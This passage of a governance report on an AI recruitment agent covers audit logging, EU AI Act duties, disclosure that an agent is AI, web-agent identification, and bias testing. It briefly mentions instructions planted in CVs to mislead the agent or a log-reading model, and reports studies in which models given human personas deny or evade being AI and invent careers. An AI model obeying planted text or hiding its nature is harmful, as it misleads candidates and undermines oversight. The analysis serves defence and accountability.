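Records added since the last hash was lodged can still be altered without detection, so lodging a hash every hour is better than once a month. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar proposal in IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, which would link every action to a cryptographic chain of evidence. They call the resulting logs tamper-proof, but "tamper-evident" would be more accurate because a chain reveals changes without preventing them.

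A hash chain also can't detect a record that was false when it was written, or one that the software never wrote. The employer can find some missing records by comparing the log's totals with a supplier's. If the email service sent 1,604 rejections in a month and the log contains 1,600, four messages went out by a route the log doesn't cover.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act will make some of this compulsory for the recruitment agent. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be built to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

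Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 26 gives the deployer the same duty. The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that deployers must monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. An employer that stores its logs but never reviews them is unlikely to notice such a risk in time.

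These duties apply to recruitment systems from 2 December 2027, the date Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* gives for all uses listed in Annex III. The exemption for older systems with unchanged designs also applies.

The Act requires the provider and the employer to keep only logs "under their control". If the recruitment agent runs on the provider's servers and the employer sees only a dashboard, the employer may have very little to keep. The employer's contract should therefore include a right to copy the log, even though the Act already has a retention rule.

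The Act also leaves most of the log's contents unspecified. It lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for recruitment, and technical standards don't yet provide one. Marcelin (2026) reports in the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* that by October only one harmonised standard for the Act had appeared, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

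People disagree about how much Article 12 requires. The paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks, a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls, versions and errors is not enough to comply. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercised, which a purely technical log misses. The paper proposes a minimum record of the interaction between people and the system.

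Run 1183 supports the practical point, since the approval screen was part of the fault. The legal point is less certain. The drafters required a record of who verified the result only for biometric systems, which suggests they did not mean to require it generally. But an employer probably could not monitor a recruitment agent properly without knowing what its reviewers saw. Recording that costs almost nothing, so an employer has little reason to wait for a court to settle the question.

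Six months is also short for hiring disputes. In the Workday case, other applicants could still join the age claim more than two years after the suit began. An employer that deleted every log after six months would have had no record of most of the applications in dispute. It is safer to keep the main evidence until the deadline for legal claims has passed, and to have a way to stop automatic deletion when a complaint arrives. The European Union has also given its AI Office the power to order companies to retain data and documents for systems the office supervises directly.

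### Full logs and data protection law

A complete log of the recruitment agent would contain the CVs, chat transcripts, scores and contact details of about 2,000 people a month. Some candidates will have mentioned an illness or a disability. The log would also contain personal data about recruiters, including how many seconds they spend on each approval. The employer has divided the agent's access so that no task can reach all the data, but a carelessly designed log would collect it in one place. Bengio and colleagues report that Google treats logs as a target for attackers and recommends securing them independently.

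The European Union's 2026 amendments to the AI Act state that data protection law still applies to personal data processed in connection with the Act's rights and obligations. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and must not keep it longer than that purpose requires. The AI Act's retention rules apply unless data protection law provides otherwise. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* treats the Act's six-month minimum as a baseline for planning how long to keep logs.

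Until December 2027, an employer can't cite Article 26 as its reason for keeping a recruitment log, because the article's duty to keep logs doesn't yet apply. It needs another reason, such as answering complaints or defending legal claims, and should write that reason down. Once the duty applies, the same goes for any log it keeps beyond the required period.

Logging less is the obvious way to reduce the conflict, but it can destroy the evidence. If the log omitted the text of CVs, nobody could find out whether a planted instruction had moved one candidate to the top of the ranking. It is usually better to keep the content and make it harder to reach:

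- The main log uses codes for candidates and staff, and the list that links codes to names is stored elsewhere.
- CVs and transcripts sit in a separate, encrypted store. The log holds only a reference to each document and its hash, which proves that nobody has swapped it.
- The logging software removes passwords and access tokens before it writes a record.
- Investigators open personal content only for a stated case, and the system records that they did.

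Hash chains also complicate deletion, because deleting a record breaks the chain. The employer can avoid this by storing personal content separately and putting only its hash in the chained records. It can then delete the content when the retention period ends without breaking the chain. The hash of something short, such as a name, could still reveal the name, because anyone could hash a list of likely names and look for a match. The software should therefore add a long random number to the content before hashing it, and delete that number along with the content.

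The employer can then keep a record of times, versions, tool calls and approvals for longer than the CVs. This record may still count as personal data while someone can link the codes to people, so it also needs a deletion date. But keeping only this record intrudes much less on candidates' privacy than keeping everything, and it would still have been enough to find the calendar fault.

### More records than anyone can read

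Storage is not a serious constraint. If each of the 2,000 monthly runs has 40 steps and each step takes 4 KB, the log grows by 320 MB a month (2,000 × 40 × 4 KB), or just under 2 GB in six months. Saving the model's full input at each step, at 100 KB a step, would take 8 GB a month, which is still cheap to store.

Reading the log takes much more work. The same 2,000 runs produce 80,000 records. At ten seconds each, reading them would take about 222 hours a month, more than the roughly 168 hours a full-time employee works. Other agents' logs can take even longer to read. Kaptein and colleagues have seen single runs of thousands of steps. Reading isolated records would save time but could miss a fault that is visible only across several of them. In run 1183, neither the calendar error nor the rejection request would have looked alarming alone.

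Readers of these records also need different amounts of detail. In the interviews by Naik and colleagues, one developer wanted to know what information an agent had each time it made a decision, while others thought summaries served ordinary users better. Naik and colleagues conclude that full detail may overwhelm users, but summaries may hide what an auditor needs. This conflict is plausible, but their evidence about auditors is thin because all 13 participants worked for the same company and had built the systems themselves.

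The employer can largely meet different readers' needs by producing several views from one log. A candidate who complains gets a short account of the decision, a recruiter gets a plain list of what the agent did, and an investigator gets the full log. The recruiter's list is similar to the "action ledger" that, according to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI recommends so that users can check an agent's work without approving each step. Each line in the shorter views should link to the full record behind it.

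It is tempting to have a language model write the summaries or look for problems, and for 80,000 records this may be worth doing. But the model may leave out the one detail that mattered. The log also reproduces whatever candidates wrote, so text planted in a CV to deceive the recruitment agent could deceive the model that reads the log as well. For faults that the employer can describe exactly, simple automatic alerts are more dependable. For the recruitment agent, it could start with these:

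- a tool error followed by a rejection request in the same run
- a rejection that a recruiter approved in under 20 seconds
- more than five refused calls in one run
- a model or instruction version that nobody has approved

The first alert would have caught run 1183 at 09:02, almost three hours before the recruiter approved the rejection. Alerts find only faults that someone has already thought of, so staff should also read some randomly chosen runs in full. Reading ten runs a week would take a little over an hour at ten seconds a record, and staff can add an alert for each new kind of fault they find.

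## Disclosing that an agent is an agent

A job candidate interviewed in a chat window needs to know from the start that the interviewer is software. The candidate can then decide whether to mention an illness, check a doubtful answer with a person or ask for a human interviewer. An action log is useful later, to someone investigating what went wrong.

The recruitment agent talks directly to candidates. It also contacts third parties who never chose to use it, such as the interviewers whose interviews it schedules and, if the employer extends its permissions, candidates' referees. Finally, it connects to websites and other software, often with no person on the other side. EU law requires disclosure to candidates and third parties but not to software, so website operators rely on technical identification and their own terms of use.

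### The duty to tell people

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The system counts as AI. A fixed out-of-office reply does not.
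2. The provider intends it to interact with people, meaning a two-way exchange. One question and one reply are enough, and the system may start the conversation.
3. The interaction is direct, so the system itself communicates with the person, usually in real time or close to it.
4. The other party is a natural person, who may be a consumer or a professional. Contact between machines, including between AI agents, falls outside the duty if the output isn't meant to reach a person.

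The recruitment agent's chat clearly meets all four. Its ranking work does not, because candidates exchange nothing with that part of the system. Whether rejection emails do is less clear, since a recruiter approves each one and the text is standard. The European Commission accepts that AI output needs no notice if a person has properly reviewed it and sent it as the main correspondent, but warns that the mere possibility of human review is not enough. A six-second approval, like the one in run 1183, would be poor evidence of proper review. Labelling every message the agent sends is simpler.

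The duty falls on the provider, here the recruitment software company, which must build the notice into the product for whoever uses it. An employer becomes the provider if it develops an agent in-house, or if it modifies an existing system and puts it into service under its own name. Otherwise Article 50(1) places no duty on the employer. Article 26(11) will separately require deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. For recruitment, that duty starts with the other high-risk rules in December 2027, and one notice can cover both duties. The exemption for older high-risk designs doesn't cover Article 50, so an agent first sold in 2025 already needs its notice.

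People must have this information by the start of their first interaction. The Commission's summary, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, adds that it must be clear, distinguishable and accessible. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the guidelines recommend reminders in riskier settings, such as complaints handling or conversations with vulnerable people. The system must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks or seems confused about it. The Commission expects at least one notice per session, so a candidate who returns to the chat after two days should see it again.

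The duty doesn't apply where it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that the system is an AI. The European Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", and general awareness that chatbots exist does not count. An HR assistant that only trained staff use could qualify, so the exception might cover the recruiters' own use of the agent. It wouldn't cover candidates, who are members of the public and may include school leavers, older people and people with disabilities. The only other exception is for systems that the law authorises for fighting crime.

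Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A provider with a turnover of €2 billion risks a fine of up to €60 million, and a small one with a turnover of €10 million risks up to €300,000. Any affected person can complain to the national authority. The guidelines aren't binding, but the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

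### Wording that passes and wording that fails

The Act does not prescribe any wording for the disclosure. The guidelines give examples, and *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives another.

| Wording or method | Enough by itself? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "You are interacting with an AI system", shown as the chat opens | Yes | Plain and hard to miss |
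| "This is an AI-powered assistant", spoken at the start of a call | Yes | Identifies the speaker as AI in words |
| "I am a digital assistant" | No | Leaves open whether a person is replying |
| "Services on this website use AI" | No | Doesn't identify this conversation |
| "This system uses LLMs" | No | Names a technology that many people won't recognise |
| A clause in the terms and conditions | No | Most people won't read it |
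| An invisible watermark or hidden data | No | The person cannot perceive it |
| A special tone at the start of a call | No | Useful only alongside words |

The "digital assistant" example is AKOS's own application of the Commission's warning against generic references to an "assistant". Many people work remotely under the job title "virtual assistant", so a candidate could easily take "digital assistant" to mean a person. Adding "AI" removes the ambiguity. Human-like presentation can bring it back, so giving the agent a first name and a photograph of a smiling recruiter weakens any notice the provider displays.

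### A notice for the recruitment agent

The European Commission also expects agents to disclose on whose behalf they act. This goes further than Article 50(1), which requires only that people know they are dealing with AI, so a court might not enforce it. It costs one sentence, though, and a candidate or referee has an obvious interest in the answer. A suitable notice for the chat would be:

> You are chatting with an AI system, not a person. [Employer]'s recruitment team uses it to ask about your experience and rank your application against others for this job. If a recruiter selects you, it will also book your interview. Recruiters check the ranking and must approve any rejection. You can contact [name] on [phone number] or at [email address] to speak to a person or ask for a different kind of interview.

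The first sentence meets the legal duty. The description of the agent's role prepares for the 2027 rule, and it matters to candidates, who might otherwise think the chat only collects information. Article 50(1) doesn't require a human contact, but without one a candidate who objects to the agent can only withdraw. The contact should be a recruiter who can take over the interview. Complaints about a decision would still go to the HR adviser named in the register.

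Everything in the notice has to be true. If it says recruiters check the ranking and they don't, the employer must either have them check it or delete the sentence.

The chat software should display the notice as fixed text before the agent's first message and keep an "AI" label visible beside the box where candidates type. If the employer relies on the model to introduce itself, the model may occasionally omit the notice. The text must work with a screen reader and appear in the language of the chat. The action log should record which version each candidate saw and when, since the provider may have to prove it.

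Emails need a shorter label at the top, such as "An AI system sent this message for [employer]". Providers often can't predict whom an agent will contact. In that case, the Commission expects them to design the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person, including one acting for a company. A third party, such as a referee at a small firm, should therefore get the same label as a candidate.

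The person instructing the agent also needs reminders at key steps, such as approvals, including when the agent has relied on another AI system's output. This could matter in hiring, where a candidate may use a personal agent to answer a recruitment agent's interview questions. Article 50(1) wouldn't require the two agents to identify themselves to each other if no person reads the exchange. But a recruiter who later reads the answers would want to know whether a person or an agent wrote them. The recruitment agent may be unable to tell, so the employer could ask candidates directly and show their replies on the approval screen.

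### Whether agents admit it when asked

A candidate may miss the notice, forget it or suspect that a person has taken over, so it is important how the agent replies when asked directly whether it is human. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested this for the UK's AI Security Institute, using six models in text and two of those in voice. It put 20 versions of the question to each model, such as "Are you a human?" and "Am I talking to a computer program right now?", under 35 sets of instructions. Each combination was repeated ten times, which gave 7,000 text cases per model. The voice tests repeated these cases in six synthetic voices, which gave 42,000 per model.

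The instructions fell into four types. Some described a helpful assistant, and some gave the model a human character, such as a 20-year-old called Jane. Others added an order never to break character or never to admit to being AI. Only a clear statement that the speaker was AI counted as disclosure, so an evasive answer counted as a failure.

Most of the models disclosed that they were AI almost every time when acting as helpful assistants, although Hume's EVI did so much less often. Giving the models a human character was enough to cut disclosure to under 50 per cent in most of the text models. When the instructions forbade the model to admit to being AI, every text model disclosed in less than 1.5 per cent of cases. Putting "Always disclose you are AI when asked" before the other instructions still left disclosure below 25 per cent when a later line forbade it. Voice made no consistent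 difference. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed more often in speech than in text, while EVI's results were mixed.

The measurement seems sound, because the model that graded the answers agreed with human graders on 198 of 200. But the conversations were not very realistic, since each consisted of one question in English and none of the characters was a recruiter. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o and several of the others tested, so the percentages may not hold for an agent bought today.

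*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) came closer to a workplace setting. Diep tested 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with four professional identities and two neutral set-ups. Each model had 50 four-question conversations in each of the six conditions, giving 19,200 answers in total. The models acknowledged being AI in 99.8 to 99.9 per cent of answers in the neutral set-ups, but in an average of only 36.2 per cent when given a professional identity.

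| Instructions | Answers that acknowledged being AI |
|---|---|
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| None | 99.8% |
| Financial adviser | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

Diep asked the models about their expertise, such as how they had acquired their knowledge, but never asked directly whether they were AI. The other 64 per cent of answers therefore should not be counted as denials of being AI. The instructions had also given the models a human career to describe. Some answers were still plainly false, including accounts of medical school and thousands of operations. The recruitment agent should not claim a 15-year career when a candidate asks how long it has worked in recruitment.

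Individual models varied widely around this average, disclosing that they were AI in anywhere from 2.8 to 74.2 per cent of answers across the four professional identities. A model's size was a poor predictor of its disclosure rate, so an employer can't assume that a larger or more expensive model will disclose more often.

Diep then tried small changes to the neurosurgeon instructions, using 3,200 answers for each version. With an added line telling the model to be truthful if anyone asked what it really was, disclosure rose from 22.7 per cent to 66.6 per cent. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2 per cent, and telling the model that it was role-playing lowered it to 12.4 per cent. The effect of the specific instruction varied widely between models, from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 89.5.

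Together, the two studies suggest that a specific instruction to be honest about being AI often helps when nothing contradicts it, but a contrary instruction can largely cancel the effect. Gausen and colleagues argue that developers should train disclosure into the model, because a company using the model can leave out a label but can't so easily remove trained behaviour. The models they tested lacked this protection, since a single sentence was enough to suppress disclosure. Disclosure on request also doesn't help people who never think to ask. A fixed notice and an honest answer when asked are therefore both necessary.

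Gausen and colleagues would let a model stay in character if someone asks about its role, for example "Are you a maths tutor?". In hiring, it is safer for the agent to disclose that it is an AI even when asked about its role. A candidate who asks "Are you the recruiter?" may well want to know whether a person is reading the answers, and the Commission expects disclosure when someone seems confused.

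For the recruitment agent, the provider should remove any invented human biography and include the specific instruction. It can also add a filter that gives a fixed answer to questions about the agent's identity. The employer can then test the finished product by asking each of Gausen and colleagues' 20 questions ten times, during realistic interviews and under the exact instructions it will use. If all 200 answers are correct, the failure rate for such questions is probably below about 1.5 per cent (3 divided by 200, a common rule of thumb for 95 per cent confidence). This estimate assumes that the 200 tests are independent, but repeats of the same question are not entirely independent. The employer should repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model or the instructions.

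### What disclosure costs

Disclosure can make people less willing to deal with an agent. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers. When chatbots said what they were before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7 per cent. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were more abrupt, and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

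Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) found a similar effect on cooperation in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*. Participants played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Some believed, rightly or wrongly, that their opponent was a person, and others that it was a bot. Bots were better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when participants knew they were playing a bot. Participants' prejudice against bots persisted even after they had experienced a bot's cooperation.

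These are good experiments, but they predate today's language models, and people have since had years to get used to chatbots. Neither involved job applicants, who have a stronger reason to continue than someone receiving an unexpected sales call. The more likely harm in hiring is that candidates give shorter, less friendly answers, so the agent ranks them lower. If some groups of candidates react more strongly than others, the effect could also skew the rankings against those groups.

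How much it matters that disclosure reduces sales or cooperation depends partly on why people hold back. If they wrongly think a competent agent is useless, disclosure leads them to turn down help that would have served them. If they prefer not to deal with a machine, the extra sales or cooperation came from keeping them ignorant, and losing it hardly harms them. Both probably happen. In hiring, the case for disclosure is strong either way, because the decision matters a great deal to the candidate, who can't easily get the same job elsewhere.

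The sales experiment also suggested that disclosing later in the conversation reduces the loss. EU law rules this out, since the information must come by the start of the first interaction. An employer can still test different wordings of the notice and offer a human alternative. If 5 per cent of the 2,000 monthly applicants choose a person and each conversation takes 20 minutes, the alternative takes about 33 hours of staff time a month. That is substantial, but the employer can also compare the agent's interviews with the human ones.

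Disclosure also does not guarantee that people will be suitably cautious. Diep cites a 2024 user study by Metzger and colleagues in which an authoritative conversational style increased trust, and telling people beforehand about possible inaccuracies did not reduce it. A candidate who has read the notice may still believe a confident, wrong answer about the salary, so the agent's answers need to be accurate even with a notice.

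### Identifying an agent to a website

A website's server has to admit or refuse a visitor within milliseconds, so it can't rely on a notice in plain language. The recruitment agent would face this check if, for example, the employer let it open candidates' online portfolios. Its internal credentials wouldn't help, because they prove its identity only to systems that already recognize it.

Visiting software usually names itself in a line of text called the user-agent header. Any program can put any name there, so an agent can pass for an ordinary browser and a malicious program can pass for a well-known agent. A digital signature is much harder to fake. Web Bot Auth, a scheme that builds on an internet standard for signing web requests, works roughly like this:

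1. The company running the agent creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
2. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to sign details such as the website's name and the time at which the signature expires.
3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. Only someone with the private key could have produced it.
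4. The website admits the agent, limits it or refuses it.

Because the signature covers the website's name, someone who intercepts a request can't reuse it at another site, and the expiry time limits how long they can reuse it at the same one. The signature identifies who runs the agent, but doesn't establish that the agent will behave well or that the person it claims to represent has authorised it.

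An agent needs a further credential to prove its authority. The European Commission suggests using the EU's digital identity wallets and the proposed European Business Wallets, which can hold electronic attestations of an agent's identity and permissions. The recruitment agent's attestation might confirm that it acts for the employer and may contact referees but not make job offers. The Commission presents this as one way of disclosing an agent to people, and only "to the extent feasible". Article 50(1) does not require the same information to be disclosed to a website's software.

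An agent that identifies itself is also easier for a website to block than one that looks like a browser, which creates an incentive not to disclose. This has become a serious commercial dispute.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop for users. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. According to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*, Amazon alleged that Comet had entered its site without authorisation.

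The dispute is about whose permission counts. Customers had asked the assistant to use their accounts, but Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. On 9 March 2026 a federal district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that restricts a party until the case is decided. According to JOLT Digest, from Harvard's law and technology journal, the court distinguished the user's consent from the platform's authorisation and held that Perplexity lost its right of access when Amazon withdrew permission.

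The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, cancelled the injunction on 4 August. It held that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under the federal law, and Eric Goldman's blog's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) notes that the claim under Californian law was weak for the same reasons. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the court's August warning that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

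The decision is important but narrow. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) says that no earlier decision had settled the question and stresses that the court answered it on the facts presented. ComplexDiscovery adds that the record was preliminary and that nobody's final liability has been decided. It also points to a practical difficulty, since the evidence of what an agent did may be split between the user's device, the user's account and the AI company's systems.

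Amazon has since changed its approach in the Perplexity case, which is now back before the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also just begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, telling users that an unauthorised agent breached the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see users' passwords or payment methods.

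Amazon has a good argument for requiring agents to identify themselves, because a shop that can't recognise an agent can't easily trace a faulty order or distinguish a customer's assistant from a thief with a stolen password. Amazon's argument for a right to refuse agents is weaker, because a large retailer may also want to keep out assistants that send customers to competitors. Rules could require agents to identify themselves while limiting the grounds on which a dominant website may turn them away. Without such limits, websites can shut out agents that identify themselves, while disguised agents still get in.

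The ruling offers the recruitment agent little protection. The Fashion Law article explains that the court regarded Comet's assistant as a tool, with the user's own browser connecting to Amazon. The recruitment agent runs overnight on a company's servers with no user present, so a court might well find that the provider or the employer accessed the website. Even where anti-hacking law doesn't apply, a website can still rely on its terms of use or block the agent. The employer should therefore have the agent sign its requests and use official connections where they exist. If a site doesn't allow the agent, a recruiter can open the candidate's portfolio instead.

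## Testing the agent for bias

If disclosure leads women or older people to give shorter answers than other candidates, nobody could tell from any single chat that the agent was ranking them lower for it. Bias of this kind is visible only across many decisions, so the employer has to compare how the agent treats whole groups of applicants. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Choose which of the agent's decisions to test and which groups to compare.
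2. Choose a measure of fairness and write down what result will trigger an investigation.
3. Compute the measure from real outcomes.
4. Look for the cause of any gap.
5. Repeat the test on a schedule and after every change to the agent.

The obvious decision to test first is who gets an interview. The test should compare applicants by the characteristics that discrimination law protects where they live, which usually include at least sex, ethnicity, age and disability. It should also compare combinations of these characteristics, because an agent could treat women and Black applicants acceptably on average and still reject too many Black women.

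### The impact ratio

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the agent selects. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 1,200 of the month's 2,000 applicants are men and 800 are women.

| | Applicants | Interviews | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,200 | 264 | 22% | 1.00 |
| Women | 800 | 136 | 17% | 0.77 |

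Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of possible discrimination. The recruitment agent's ratio is 0.77, and five more interviews for women would have raised it to at least 0.80. The result is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that anyone broke the law.

The employer also needs to know whether chance could explain the gap. The usual test divides the difference between the two rates by the size of difference that chance alone typically produces:

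z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall selection rate, 20 per cent. The result is 0.05 / 0.0183, or about 2.7. If sex made no difference to selection, a gap this large in either direction would occur in about 6 months out of 1,000, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

A smaller employer might have 120 male and 80 female applicants and interview 26 of the men and 14 of the women. The ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's is 0.81, which passes the four-fifths rule, but z is only 0.7, so the result proves little. Moving one interview from a woman to a man would cut the ratio to 0.72, and moving one from a man to a woman would raise it to 0.90. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.45 to 1.45, so the figures are consistent with an agent that selects women at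 half the rate of men or one that clearly favours women. This employer should combine several months of data before drawing any conclusion.

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, point out that the four-fifths rule ignores sampling error, which makes it easy to enforce but also means that small samples can easily trigger it. Relying on z alone can flag trivial differences in large samples. With 120,000 men and 80,000 women, selection rates of 22 and 21.5 per cent would give a z of about 2.7, though the ratio is a harmless 0.98. It makes sense to look at both the ratio and z.

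### Why two other measures conflict

Unlike the impact ratio, equal error rates and calibration take account of whether applicants could do the job. An agent has equal error rates if it passes over the same share of suitable applicants in every group and picks the same share of unsuitable ones for interview. An agent is calibrated if its scores match the actual share of suitable applicants in each group. Among applicants it rates as 75 per cent likely to be suitable, for example, 75 per cent of the men and 75 per cent of the women are suitable.

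An agent with imperfect predictions cannot satisfy both criteria if the share of suitable applicants (the base rate) differs between groups. For example, suppose the recruitment agent sorts applicants into two bands and selects everyone in the upper one. Among both men and women, three-quarters of the upper band and one-eighth of the lower band are suitable, so the agent is calibrated.

| | Men | Women |
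|---|---|---|
| Upper band (interviewed) | 264, of whom 198 suitable | 136, of whom 102 suitable |
| Lower band (not interviewed) | 936, of whom 117 suitable | 664, of whom 83 suitable |
| Base rate | 315 of 1,200 (26%) | 185 of 800 (23%) |
| Suitable applicants missed | 117 of 315 (37%) | 83 of 185 (45%) |
| Unsuitable applicants interviewed | 66 of 885 (7.5%) | 34 of 615 (5.5%) |

A three-point difference in the base rate has produced an eight-point difference in how often the agent misses suitable people. To bring the women's figure down to 37 per cent, the employer would need to find about 14 more suitable women in the lower band. Only one in eight women in that band is suitable, and the agent can't identify which, so this would take about 114 extra interviews. After that, 47 per cent of the women interviewed would be suitable, against 75 per cent of the men, so selection would no longer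 indicate the same likelihood of suitability for both. The employer would also interview 22 per cent of the unsuitable women but still only 7.5 per cent of the unsuitable men.

Darapaneni and colleagues, who list six definitions of fairness, call this the impossibility result. A better agent makes fewer mistakes of both kinds and so reduces the conflict, but somebody still has to decide which measure comes first. Statistics can't settle that, because it is a decision about who should be harmed by the agent's mistakes. In the example, the head of recruitment should make it, with legal advice and after hearing from staff and, if possible, applicants. Neither the software company nor whoever runs the test should make it for the employer. The head of recruitment should also decide before seeing the first results, because afterwards it will be very tempting to choose whichever measure the agent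 happens to pass.

For recruitment, the impact ratio is probably the best warning sign of bias, because calculating it doesn't require judging who was suitable. The share of suitable applicants the agent passes over is a good second measure, because being wrongly passed over is the mistake that hurts applicants most. Calibration deserves more weight if recruiters see the scores and rely on them. An employer should take legal advice before correcting a gap between groups by setting a lower threshold for one of them, since that may itself be unlawful discrimination.

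The table above also assumes that employers know how many suitable applicants the agent rejected. They rarely do, because they find out how good people are only by interviewing or hiring them. Recruiters can estimate the number by assessing a random sample of rejected applications without seeing names or scores. With 200 applications from each group, the estimated share of suitable people could still be off by four or five percentage points in either direction. If recruiters undervalue women's experience, the base rates will also be wrong, and the agent will look fairer than it is.

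### Looking for the cause

The totals for men and women may differ because they applied for different jobs. For example, half the men but fewer than a fifth of the women might have applied for engineering jobs, which had more interview places.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering jobs | 180 of 600 (30%) | 45 of 150 (30%) |
| Office jobs | 84 of 600 (14%) | 91 of 650 (14%) |
| All jobs | 264 of 1,200 (22%) | 136 of 800 (17%) |

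The agent selects men and women at identical rates for each kind of job, yet the overall ratio is still 0.77. The employer should therefore examine its adverts and the agent's chat rather than change how the agent ranks people. If the agent suggests other vacancies to candidates, it may be steering women towards office jobs. A fair-looking total can also hide bias when the agent favours men for one job and women for another, so the test should cover each type of job as well as the total.

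If the gap remains within each job, the next step is to find the criterion behind it. A penalty for career breaks will usually disadvantage women more than men. Other causes have no obvious link to any group. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that language models prefer résumés they wrote to ones by people or other models, even when the quality is the same. This preference over human-written résumés ranged from 67 to 82 per cent across the major models in the study. If younger applicants more often use the same model as the employer's agent, the preference would show up as age bias.

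### Paired tests

A paired test checks whether the agent reacts to a person's sex or ethnicity itself. The tester gives the agent two invented applications that are identical except for the name. Outcome figures aren't enough to show this, because real applicants differ in many other ways. Paired testing comes from studies of human recruiters. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers sent out more than 83,000 applications and distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

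Only the pairs that get different decisions carry any information. Let b be the number of pairs in which the agent picks only the man, and c the number in which it picks only the woman. McNemar's test, the standard one for such data, computes:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If the name makes no difference, b and c should be about equal, and the result will exceed 3.84 only about 5 per cent of the time. Suppose the employer tests 500 pairs and the decisions differ in 30 of them, 21 in the man's favour and 9 in the woman's. The result is (21 − 9 − 1)² / 30, or 4.03, which is just enough to suggest that the names matter.

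The tester also has to run each application several times, because a language model may score the same text differently on each attempt. In one test by Morla and colleagues, a model called Haiku scored each of 24 candidate profiles under six names that signalled different combinations of race and gender. The highest and lowest of the six scores differed by an average of 11.6 points out of 100. When the researchers resubmitted identical applications, the scores varied so much that six of them would have been just as far apart with no change of name. Without these repeat runs, the gap would have looked like serious discrimination.

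An earlier draft of the paper wrongly compared the spread across six names with the difference between two runs of the same application. The spread across six is larger on average even without bias. Two dice differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six dice differ by 4.1. If scores follow a bell curve, the average spread across six is 2.25 times the average difference between two. A sounder method is to shuffle the group labels within each set of six thousands of times and count how often the gap between group averages is at least as big as in the real data.

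The order in which the agent reads applications can matter as much as the names. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had models rank four candidates at a time and found that being listed first moved a candidate up 0.11 of a place, an effect at least comparable to that of any name. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of cultural markers that remain in anonymised résumés, deals with this by running every comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time.

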